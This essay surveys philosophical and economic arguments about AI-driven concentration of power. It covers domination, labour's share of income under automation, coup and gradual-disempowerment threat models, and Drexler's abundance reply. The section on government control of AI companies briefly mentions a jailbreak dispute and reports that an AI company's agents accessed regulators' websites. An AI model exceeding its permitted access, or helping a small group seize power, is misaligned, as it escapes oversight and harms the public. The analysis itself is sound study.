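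This makes Kolodny's view a better basis than Pettit's for objecting to unequal shares of influence as such. But two of its features matter for AI. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, greater power subordinates someone only if it registers with them, for instance because the stronger person uses it or the weaker one submits to it. A rich person's influence that nobody notices would not subordinate anyone, though it might still dominate them. Kolodny also holds that only individual people can be superior or inferior. A citizen could be subordinate to the head of an AI company, but not to the company, and presumably not to its software, whereas Pettit's account also covers domination by organisations.

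*Democracy and Social Equality* argues that unequal political power doesn't itself make people social unequals, and that any link between the two is contingent. For example, a mayor may have far more power than a baker, but they can still treat each other as equals at the market.

*What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) points out that elected officials have wide discretion between elections. Arguments from equality give good reasons to prefer representative government to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but they also make it look suspect. If every large difference in power were wrong, every prime minister would wrong the citizens. Most people accept prime ministers, presumably because voters can remove them and courts can restrain them. This suggests that how people acquire power and answer for it matters more than how much they have.

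### Power exercised through AI systems

Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, applies these ideas to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Examples include search engines and software that allocates hospital care. One person can affect millions through such a system. These systems can also make existing power more effective. For example, a lender that once had to chase a missed car payment can now disable the car automatically.

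Lazar argues that such power raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination (a community's ability to shape its shared life according to its own values). These objections apply even when the power serves good ends. A large enough benefit might outweigh them, but fully answering them requires that the power serve justified ends, that its holders follow proper procedures, and that they have the authority to use it. Lazar calls these the "what", "how" and "who" standards.

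Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic illustrates the "who" standard. Phone apps could help identify people an infected person had met, and they would probably have worked best if health workers could combine the data with their own interviews. But that could have created a central database of people's contacts. Google and Apple chose a decentralised system, which protected privacy better but could not support the interviews. Lazar finds it deeply counterintuitive that two companies, rather than the health authorities of democratic countries, had the authority to decide, even if they struck the right balance.

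The "how" standard requires that those in charge treat similar cases alike, that people can understand and contest decisions about them, and that decision-makers can lose their positions for persistent misconduct. Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) explains that such limits matter for equality because if A has power over B, but B can force A to follow the rules, B also has power over A. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar accepts that power over others is not always wrong all things considered, but holds that these objections to it must be answered.

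Suppose a company's AI system allocates hospital beds and saves more lives than the officials who used to do it. The system meets the "what" standard but may fail the other two. A legislature could choose the system's goals, and patients could gain a right of appeal, while the hospitals keep using the same software. People would then gain influence without giving up the medical benefits. These changes may be hard to make if nobody can explain the system's decisions.

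Automation might even reduce domination. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and don't make harsher decisions when hungry or in a bad mood. But Sparks and Jayaram add that an algorithm must not simply carry out its creators' will. If a bank uses one to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions. Otherwise, they depend on the people who set its rules instead of on the clerk who used to apply them.

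### If the ruler is better

Defenders of expert rule reply that people may be better off with less say. Jason Brennan, for example, argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting political participation. The political scientist Robert Dahl answered such proposals partly by saying that no group of people has the knowledge and virtue needed to rule. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human institution, might seem to have the knowledge.

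Another answer is that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietician may know exactly what someone should eat without having the right to control what they eat.

But Estlund warns against dismissing the prospect of wiser rule too quickly. Many people who value equal power for its own sake accept that the results of government matter too. If expert rule would halve the number of children who die each year, equal power would have to be extremely important to justify refusing it.

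The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do, a test that expert rule might pass. A patient need not understand pharmacology to follow the advice of a doctor with a good record. Rost objects that people must be able to judge the record for themselves, which may be impossible if the authority is much more capable than they are. Rost also concludes that, on Pettit's account, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate citizens who had no effective control over it.

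The case for expert rule counts more against a strong version of premise 4 than against a weak one. On the weak version, losing power is one harm among others, and the kindly master is good evidence for this. On the strong version, no rise in consumption can make up for the loss. That seems false for very poor people, who might reasonably give up a vote for clean water and medicine. It is more plausible for people who already live well, because an extra holiday matters less to them than protection from arbitrary power. The conclusion that growth can't compensate for concentrated influence requires the strong version, at least for the gains that AI would actually bring.

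### What one vote is worth

In a large country, people with equal influence each have very little. Lovett notes that each vote has a very small chance of changing an election. If a million other people vote at random for one of two candidates, the chance of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about 1 in 1,250. If each is even slightly more likely to choose one candidate, say 51% to 49%, the chance is practically zero.

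The result is similar when influence is measured in shares. In a country of ten million people with equal influence, each has a ten-millionth of the total. If one person seizes half of all influence and the rest share what remains, everyone else loses about a twenty-millionth of the total. That loss, considered by itself, is hard to see as a serious harm. Brennan accordingly argues that political liberties are not very valuable to most people.

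One reply is that a vote also gives its holder status. González-Ricoy and Queralt reject Brennan's claim that political liberties have no real value of this kind, and argue that they are part of what makes citizens social equals. When a country denies women the vote, it treats them as inferior, even though no individual woman's vote would have decided an election. This argument is strongest when a law openly excludes some people, and weaker when everyone keeps the vote but a few companies become more influential, because no law then marks anyone as inferior.

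A better reply is that votes also protect people as members of groups. A million people who share an interest can often decide an election together, although none could alone. If one person gains enough influence to overrule all of them, each loses only a tiny share of influence, but together they lose the ability to protect themselves. The harm is mainly what that person can now do to them.

### Checks or equal shares

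If the harm lies there, checks on power may matter more than equal shares of it. A permanent religious minority, for example, may benefit more from courts that protect freedom of worship than from an equal vote that never changes the result.

Pettit told Persuasion that when he first taught in the United States, his power over his students shocked him. He introduced a check of this kind by telling them that anyone who felt he had treated them unfairly could have the matter referred to an independent examiner. For workplaces, he recommends requiring employers to follow a set procedure before firing established workers and giving workers a secure right to form unions. Each of these measures makes it harder for the stronger side to act at will, even though students and workers still have less power than professors and employers.

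Even when there are checks on power, the distribution of influence still matters, because somebody has to enforce those checks. A court can't protect tenants for long if landlords choose the judges, and a right of appeal does little for someone who can't afford a lawyer. Rawls's concern about relative wealth therefore applies here too. Extreme inequality of influence is dangerous partly because those at the top can weaken the institutions meant to restrain them.

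Rost also warns that if the ruler is a superintelligent AI, the checks on its power can all fail together if judges, legislators and voters cannot understand what it is doing. Under ordinary governments, when one check fails, others often still work, so a court may stop an abuse that a legislature has missed.

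## The argument applied to advanced AI

Premise 3 is a forecast that advanced AI will make the world richer while leaving a few people in control of the means of power. Some writers who expect this think most people will lose influence because nobody will need their work. Others think the gap between the owners of capital and everyone else will widen, or that a small group will deliberately take control. These writers also use "power" in different senses, and not all of their arguments require it to be a share of a fixed total.

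### Being needed

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, by the blogger L Rudolf L, doesn't assume that people will be poor. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad after that wealth had doubled 16 times, they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of \$500,000. An economy run by AI might double every few months.

L Rudolf L worries that people will lose their leverage over the state. Today, a state has to pay attention when workers in an important industry strike or part of the army threatens a coup, because it depends on them. People can also tell their government that investing in them now will make the country stronger in ten years. Once AI can run the economy and the armed forces, the government can ignore both these threats and the argument for investing in people.

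Over the past few centuries, states came to treat people better partly because moral views changed and partly because richer societies could afford it. L Rudolf L thinks people overlook a third reason, that industrial states needed educated workers, prosperous customers and scientists who were free to think. AI would make generosity cheaper but remove this incentive for it. *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* likewise treats the problem as one of power, not income, arguing that people have "no leverage in any negotiation" once AI can more cheaply supply everything they contribute.

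This argument doesn't require power to be a share of a total. The ability to strike is power in Dahl's sense because it changes what others do. Workers and governments can both gain such power over each other. L Rudolf L claims that workers would lose theirs outright, whatever anyone else gained.

Shares of wealth matter more in another part of the argument, which is that advanced AI could let money replace talent. Money is currently a poor substitute for talent, because exceptional people are rare and hard to recognise, and often care more about their work than their pay. A rich company can therefore lose to a poorer one with better people. But anyone who can pay for the computers could run many copies of the best AI system. People who own capital when this becomes possible could keep their lead permanently, because nobody could overtake them by being cleverer or working harder.

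L Rudolf L adds that if liberal institutions stay strong, the rich might gain power over physical and intellectual achievements without necessarily gaining power over people. Others would then keep their rights and comforts but lose most of their chance to change the world.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from states to companies and culture. It argues that these institutions have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed people to take part in them. As AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in each role, decision-makers come under pressure to use less human labour and judgement, and rivals displace those who refuse, even if nobody plans this. The paper argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure that its citizens have a voice.

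Pressure in one area also spreads to others. For example, voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits on changing voters' and legislators' minds.

In this version, people could lose power without other people gaining it. If every company can survive only by letting AI systems make its decisions, its directors lose influence too. That would resemble Dowding's collective action problems more than a transfer from the weak to the strong. Kulveit and colleagues' argument could therefore hold even if power isn't zero-sum.

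The claim that institutions serve people *only* because they need those people is easier to challenge. Norway's government gets a lot of money from oil, which takes few workers to extract, yet the country remains democratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs most of its citizens to work. Its example is evidence that good institutions can survive becoming less dependent on citizens, but not that they can survive without depending on them at all.

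### Hammers and hands

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from income instead of leverage. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future with full automation.

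In the past, capital and labour were complements, so having more of one made the other more valuable. A third hammer is little use to a worker with two hands. When the rich bought more tools, the return on each tool fell and wages rose. Accumulation therefore corrected itself, and capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between about 20% and 40%. Robots that can use the hammers would be substitutes for workers. Owners could then keep adding capital without running short of workers to use it, and capital's share of income could rise towards 100%.

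Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, $\sigma$ is about 2. When $\sigma$ is constant,

$$\frac{\text{capital's income}}{\text{labour's income}}=c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma},$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ the amount of labour and $c$ a constant. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. If $\sigma=\tfrac12$, capital's share falls to about 0.5%. If $\sigma=2$, it rises to 83%.

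Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. They expect sufficiently advanced AI to change this.

A falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling wages. Take $\sigma=2$, keep the workforce fixed, and let capital and yearly output both start at 1. Output is then

$$Y=\left(\tfrac13\sqrt K+\tfrac23\right)^2.$$

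| Capital | Output | Total wages | Labour's share | Return on capital |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | 16 | 2.67 | 17% | 13.3% |
| 10,000 | 1,156 | 22.7 | 2% | 11.3% |

When capital reaches 10,000, workers earn 34 times as much as they did at the start but receive only 2% of all income. If all the workers went on strike and the machines produced what they could alone, the owners would lose 67% of their income with capital at 1, 17% at 100, and 2% at 10,000.

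In this example, the fraction of income that owners would lose if workers refused to work always equals labour's share, so that share measures how much pressure workers can put on owners. This connects Trammell and Patel's forecast about income to L Rudolf L's forecast about leverage, and explains how workers could lose most of their bargaining power while their wages rose.

### Whether inequality would keep growing

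How unequal incomes become also depends on who owns the capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Much of poorer households' wealth is in their homes, which are not used to build or run robots.

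If nearly all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income might reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Inequality could then keep growing, because the rich tend to save more and earn better returns, for instance from private companies that small investors can't buy into. Suppose one family's wealth grows by 10% a year and a richer family's by 12%. After 38 years, the first family is about 37 times as rich as before and the second about 74 times, so the ratio of their wealth has roughly doubled. Since both families are much richer, an objection to the result has to rest on their relative positions. Trammell and Patel raise one such objection, warning that concentrated ownership of capital would bring concentrated political and military power.

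*Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that voters in democracies tolerate inequality they dislike because they believe it brings growth. It predicts that they will vote against inequality once AI does all the work and allocates all the capital, because inequality will then no longer bring growth. Trammell and Patel also think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, since society will no longer need high rewards to encourage hard work.

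That seems a good argument against the idea of an unstoppable spiral, but it depends on votes still deciding policy, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. L Rudolf L is also sceptical that societies will choose equality, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that traces past large falls in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

Trammell and Patel reply that "real power" can come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy things, and that many people might keep the second source of power after losing the first. They compare this to fitness, which people used to get from physical work and, when that work disappeared, had to get by going to the gym. Similarly, a society could deliberately keep power widely shared after jobs stopped doing so.

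The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), agrees with Jan Kulveit's reply that people's share of useful capacity for violence would fall towards zero along with their share of capital. Even if it didn't, destruction would be a poor replacement for strikes, because strikers can go back to work once they get an agreement, but nobody can recall a released virus.

### Albrecht on labour's share and capital taxes

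Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but considers a labour share of zero a knife-edge case. Labour's share would fall to zero only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task, or if capital grew without limit relative to labour. Capital keeps growing only as long as the return on one more unit covers depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting.

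In the example above, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates but never drops below about 11%. If owners need a return of 10%, they keep accumulating forever and labour's share approaches zero. If they need 13.3%, just a few percentage points more, they stop when capital reaches 100, and labour keeps 17%.

Albrecht also observes that fast progress raises the return owners need, because each new generation of chips makes the last one less valuable. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3%, capital must earn 33% however much of it exists. Progress may make capital more productive too, so it's unclear which effect would be larger.

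This counts against the forecast that labour's share will vanish, but much less against the forecast that workers will lose leverage. In the example, a strike by workers who receive 17% of income would cost owners a quarter as much, relative to their income, as a strike by workers who receive 67%.

Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a global progressive tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they respond to a tax by accumulating less capital until the pre-tax return has risen enough to compensate them. Workers then have less equipment and earn less.

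Suppose owners need a 13.3% return after tax, and the government takes a seventh of what their capital earns. Capital must now earn about 15.6% before tax, so the capital stock eventually shrinks from 100 to 25.

| | No tax | Tax of one seventh |
|---|---:|---:|
| Output | 16 | 5.44 |
| Total wages | 2.67 | 1.56 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 0.56 |
| Wages plus revenue | 2.67 | 2.11 |
| Workers' share if they receive the revenue | 17% | 39% |

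Even if workers receive all the revenue, they end up about a fifth poorer. The loss is this large because the return on capital hardly changes as capital grows, so a lot of capital has to disappear before the return rises enough to offset even a small tax. The objection matters most during the transition to full automation, while workers still have substantial wages to lose.

But the tax also more than doubles workers' share of output. Someone who cares only about what workers can buy should oppose it, while someone who thinks influence depends on shares of income might accept the loss. Mowshowitz suspects this kind of misunderstanding between Albrecht, who seems to mean workers' absolute living standards when he denies that redistribution would help, and Trammell and Patel, who want to limit inequality.

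### Whether people would still own and control the capital

Mowshowitz grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but thinks some of the most important assumptions go unstated. One is that people will keep owning most capital, even though AI systems would be better at investing it. Another is that people will keep control of their own decisions when their advisers are far more capable than they are. A third is that whoever has the most force will respect property claims of any size, up to the ownership of galaxies.

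Mowshowitz finds such a world implausible. If the law lets AI systems own property, they will probably end up with nearly all of it. If it doesn't, they will find it hard to trade, and the system of property may stop working.

This is a serious objection to treating a share of wealth as a share of power. A billionaire's title to a factory is worth something because courts and police will remove anyone who occupies the factory. If those who control the police stop enforcing the title, the billionaire is like the deposed ruler whose successors have promised a pension. Whoever controls enforcement has the final say, and that could be voters, a dictator or AI systems. Extreme inequality of wealth is therefore less dangerous if voters keep that control, although money can help someone take it from them.

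Mowshowitz doesn't consider inequality bad in itself. If the political order were stable, Mowshowitz would gladly accept freedom from ageing and a thousand times more wealth in a world where other people own galaxies. But Mowshowitz thinks the claim that enough wealth soon becomes power is a good counterargument, and quotes the investor Paul Graham's fear that the rich will tilt elections, bribe officials for pardons or buy up news media.

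### A small group in control

In other versions of the forecast, particular people gain control. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote about this danger in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. Almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%, so power is still fairly spread out compared with what AI might make possible.

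Hadshar's profile names three routes to extreme concentration:

- **Power grabs.** A group seizes control, for instance by using AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup would otherwise need.
- **Economic forces.** Human labour loses its value, and influence passes to those who own or direct AI systems.
- **Damage to people's ability to understand events.** People can't resist a loss of power if they don't notice it or can't agree on what is happening.

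In a summary of the profile, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar adds that AI could give small groups very large workforces, and that one developer might gain a huge lead if AI systems rapidly improved AI itself.

The premise that one party's gain in power is another's loss fits power grabs best, because if one person can command the whole army, nobody else can. But L Rudolf L is unsure whether AI would make coups easier. Fewer people would have to go along with an order, but programmers could also design the software to limit who may give orders.

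*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is an even chance that both conditions hold, the figure falls to about 11.5%. The possibility that AI systems don't obey anyone needs separate consideration.

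The 23% estimate comes partly from intuition and partly from a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions, and the author gives wide ranges. It is more useful for comparing routes than for judging the total risk. Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company.

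Routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8%. nonplus gives a low figure mainly because the government of the company's home country can notice that the company is growing too strong and has the means to intervene.

### What governments can do to AI companies

The US government used such means against Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Michael Aaron Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to additional safeguards.

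The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and called the order a misunderstanding. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem.

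Whoever was right, the government needed only a letter to get Anthropic to stop running the models. It had legal authority over a company whose staff and offices it could reach, so it didn't need better AI than Anthropic had. Anthropic could negotiate over when to restore the models, but it didn't keep them running in the meantime.

Cody thinks the episode shows how hard such restrictions are to sustain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar skills but remained available throughout. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and an earlier Mythos model had completed it more often. Cody adds that export controls work better on chip-making machines, which are heavy and come from few suppliers, than on a trained model, a file that someone can send abroad in seconds.

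These are good reasons to doubt that a government can contain a capability once several companies have it. They give less reason to doubt that the government can stop a particular company from overpowering it, because it would need to restrain only that company.

The government also has to notice the danger and be willing to act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the agency that regulates US capital markets and of the Commerce Department, which had issued the June order.

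A government may also come to depend on the companies it is supposed to restrain. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects that every country's military will eventually rely on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. That would make it much harder for a government to order its supplier to switch a model off. For now, the leading companies are within a few months of each other, so a government that loses one supplier can turn to another. Cotra worries most about a scenario in which AI-driven research puts one company far ahead of the others.

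Evidence that governments can control AI companies is also less reassuring about governments themselves. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes governments that increasingly want a say in when companies release advanced models and who may use them. The Pentagon official Emil Michael has said that export controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Such powers protect citizens from a company that wants to rule them, but they also let a head of government pressure companies into cooperating. This fits nonplus's view that most of the risk involves heads of government.

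### If everyone has capable AI

Cheap and widely available AI could spread ability instead of concentrating it. L Rudolf L accepts that current AI tools let small teams do more without hiring anyone and make new skills easier to acquire. A tenant might get legal advice that before only a landlord could afford. If power means ability, most people could have much more of it.

How AI affects who wins a dispute depends on the kind of help it gives. In Tullock's model, a campaign that spends 10 against an opponent's 90 still has a 10% chance of winning if AI makes everyone's spending ten times as effective. But if free AI gives each side the equivalent of another 50, the totals become 60 and 140, and the weaker side's chance rises to 30%. So AI makes influence more equal if it gives everyone a similar amount of help, but not if the help grows in proportion to what people can spend.

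Free access to a model doesn't give people the computers needed to run many copies of it. One person may use the same model as a large company, but the company can run a million copies to search for legal loopholes, write to voters or design products. The objection from free access is therefore stronger for tasks where one good adviser is enough than for contests where the side that does more work wins.

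Giving more people powerful abilities can also create a demand for central control. Trammell and Patel mention the worry that AI will let more and more people cause havoc, for example by engineering biological weapons. Cotra suggests that if intelligent drones could quickly hunt down anyone anywhere, societies might need AI surveillance and drone police to keep assassinations under control. People could then do more, but whoever ran the police would have more power over them.

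### Losing share and losing any say

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. On this definition, a group can lose much of its share of influence and still keep its power over a decision, then lose all of that power after a small further drop in its share.

Suppose a country settles disputes by adding up the influence on each side, and its 100 citizens start with 1% each. If a company gains 40% at their expense, the citizens still have 60% between them and can overrule it together. If it gains another 11 percentage points, it has 51% and decides everything alone, although the citizens still hold 49%. In practice, the company could probably prevail with much less than 51%, because citizens rarely all act together.

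People can also lose power while their formal share of it stays the same. In a scenario that Hadshar describes in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Americans keep voting, and the candidate who offers them the nicest material benefits wins. They are happy with this because they are getting rich. But their votes no longer affect foreign policy or investment, which a handful of oligarchs decide, and those oligarchs also shape what people hear and believe.

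Trammell and Patel's mechanism predicts a loss of share if AI can replace nearly all labour and nobody redistributes capital. This forecast is reasonable even if Albrecht is right that labour's share would not fall to zero. Losing any effective say would require more, because voters, courts and rival governments or companies would all have to fail to check those in control. People could reverse a loss of share only while they could still use these checks.

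## Whether great abundance makes shares matter less

Losing part of one's share matters less if the rest is still enormous. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, based perhaps the best reply to the argument about AI on this idea, first in a 2018 talk and then in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He accepts that dividing a fixed stock of resources sets people against each other. But he argues that if AI is about to multiply the total a thousandfold, both sides gain so much from a peaceful division that a larger share isn't worth fighting for.

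Suppose A and B each hold half of a total of 1. If the total grows by 50% and A takes 90% of the new total, B has 0.15, less than a third of what it had before. If the total grows to 1,000 and A takes 90%, B has 100, which is 200 times what it had before. B therefore has less reason to risk everything to stop A. A also has less reason to seek 90%, because an equal split would already give it 500.

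### When a grab is worth the risk

Drexler values resources on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling is worth the same. If one of two sides raises its share from 50% to 90%, that adds $\ln(0.9/0.5)=\ln 1.8\approx 0.59$ to the value of its resources, whatever the total. If the total instead grows a thousandfold and the two sides still split it equally, each side gains $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$.

Suppose A can either accept an equal split or try to take 90%, and a failed attempt starts a conflict that destroys the new wealth and leaves A where it is today. If the total would grow by a factor $G$, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success, $p$, satisfies

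$$p>\frac{\ln G}{\ln (1.8\,G)}.$$

| Growth of the total | Chance of success needed |
|---:|---:|
| 1.5 times | 41% |
| 10 times | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 92% |
| 1,000,000 times | 96% |

Suppose the total is fixed and a failed grab leaves A with 10%. A risks losing $\ln 5\approx 1.6$ in utility to gain 0.59, so it needs a 73% chance of success. Thousandfold growth raises that to 92%. Few people planning a war or a coup could honestly claim to be that sure of winning.

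But the comparison also changes the outcome of a failed grab. If failure in the richer world leaves A with 10% of the thousandfold total, the threshold is 73% again, because on a logarithmic scale a given change in share is worth the same at any total. In this model, growth deters a grab only if the grab puts that growth at risk. Drexler assumes that it does, and mentions global destruction as a possible loss. That is plausible for a war between nuclear powers, but much less so for a group that gains control by lobbying or buying up assets while the economy keeps growing.

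According to a footnote in the essay, the logarithmic scale is imperfect because it treats a rise in yearly income from \$100,000 to \$200,000 as equal to a rise from \$100 million to \$200 million, although most people with \$100,000 would care far more about the first. This flaw helps the argument in one way, since the difference between 500 and 900 looks even smaller than 0.59 from today's position. But Drexler adds that people must in effect face a single decision about the whole expansion, which is different from a series of small decisions.

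Suppose thousandfold growth arrives as ten doublings, and at each one A can attempt a grab and lose only that doubling if it fails. A then needs just a 54% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. The argument therefore works best for agreements made before the growth begins. In the talk, Drexler urged people to draft such agreements early, so that when governments come to expect abundance, fighting over resources in the South China Sea will look absurd.

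### Power over others

In the future Drexler describes, billionaires could stay on top and build starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. Status would matter somewhat less if everyone lived well. But Drexler makes an exception for the desire for power over others, which he calls "problematic". Growth doesn't provide more people to command, just as it doesn't provide more servants.

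Even people with no such desire may fear those who have it. Drexler says people object to others having great resources because people tend to use such resources at others' expense. In Powell's model, the same fear leads a state to turn down a joint gain.

Rapid growth can make such leads much larger. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they start out equal, the American economy is about nine times as large as China's after ten years, and he thinks the United States could then easily crush China. China's economy would have grown 1,024-fold by then, so China would have received all of Drexler's thousandfold gain and still be in more danger than when it started.

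Drexler argues that unequal resources need not threaten anyone if defence takes far fewer resources than attack. If an attacker needs more than nine times the resources of a defender, a country with a tenth of all resources can hold off one with the other nine tenths. He believes this is technically achievable, but he leaves the full case for elsewhere, and nobody has built such defences. The argument also covers only attacks from outside, since defences controlled by a government do not protect citizens from that government.

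### A bigger moon

Alexander makes a similar argument about inequality between individuals in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, from the start of 2026. It addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared that AI would trap them in a "permanent underclass" unless they got rich within a few years. Alexander thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to end up owning nearly everything, but that these people would be fine even if that happened. He notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so their worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He adds that years of striving might get them "a moon 20% bigger than the rest of us".

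In a later note, *Open Thread 415*, Alexander gives the arithmetic behind the joke. If the economy grows a hundredfold, \$25,000 in the stock market becomes \$2.5 million. People without savings can stay as well off as they are now if they receive 1% of all wealth, because 1% of an economy 100 times as large equals all of today's. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. He expects the rich and the government to redistribute that much, since Americans now redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through the state. But he warns that workers in the first industries to be automated could suffer badly before the growth arrives.

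The sums are a good answer to the fear of poverty, but they also show how little influence the recipients might have. People living on 1% of an economy a hundred times larger than today's would have as much as today's entire income, but in Tullock's model of contests they would have only a 1% chance of winning against everyone else. As it becomes cheaper to keep others comfortable, the rich can do so by giving them a smaller share. Alexander doesn't dispute this. He calls rule by a tiny number of people a serious concern about democracy and freedom, but not about whether his readers will be poor.

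He is more relaxed about the very rich in his earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), a reply to L Rudolf L. The galaxy has about 400 billion stars, more than 130 million for each of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires. He suggests that each billionaire might declare themselves the "immortal god-king" of a colony and compete for settlers by offering better living conditions. Most settlers would never meet their ruler, and everyone they did meet would be about as rich as they were.

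This solves the problem of envy, because people mostly compare themselves with their neighbours, but not the problem of domination, because a ruler can dominate people from far away. Competition between rulers protects settlers only if they can leave, and leaving a star system takes a spaceship, which the ruler may control.

### Wants that never run out

Drexler's calculation and Alexander's sums both assume that people value additional resources less the more they already have. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that some preferences don't work like this. Someone might consider 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, or want twice as many copies of themselves. Others might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has.

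If A values resources in proportion to their amount, a grab for 90% of the thousandfold total needs only a 56% chance of success to be worthwhile, even if failure leaves A at today's level. On the logarithmic scale, the grab needed a 92% chance.

Such people may be rare today, but wealth could make them common. Suppose someone values ordinary comforts, $x$, and some limitless project, $y$, according to

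$$U=100\ln x+y.$$

When they have $x$ units of comfort, one more is worth $100/x$ to them, so they buy comforts until they have 100 units and spend everything beyond that on the project. With an income of 50, they spend nothing on the project and look just like the people in Drexler's model. With an income of 50,000, they spend 99.8% of it on the project, and an extra unit spent there is worth as much to them as the first unit spent there. The way people value money at today's incomes is therefore weak evidence of how they would value it after thousandfold growth.

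The project might be generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a larger share of resources to go to altruistic ends as people get richer, but they don't expect most resources to. Billionaires now own about \$16 trillion, which would bring in \$800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away roughly \$50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. The same rate of giving would easily meet Alexander's 1% target if the money went to people in need, but the donors would decide whether it did.

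The most sympathetic want of this kind is for a longer life. *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, ends with some people owning many more galaxies than others. One reply, *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, argues that people soon tire of larger mansions but not obviously of more years. If minds can run on computers, a person's lifespan is limited mainly by the usable energy they control, so the owner of 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one. The reply grants that the owner of one galaxy would still live for an extremely long time, but anyone who thinks death is bad at 80 needs a reason to think it stops being bad at a billion.

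The supply of galaxies is also finite. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion are within reach, so an equal division among eight billion people would give each half a galaxy. Someone who owned 1,000 galaxies would have the shares of 2,000 people.

If one group's wants have a limit and another's don't, both can get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people would be content with a good society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to create as many happy lives as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way, and the minority could have all the other galaxies. Two groups with limitless wants have much less to offer each other, but they might still find something that serves both. For example, if one group values bliss and the other values wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

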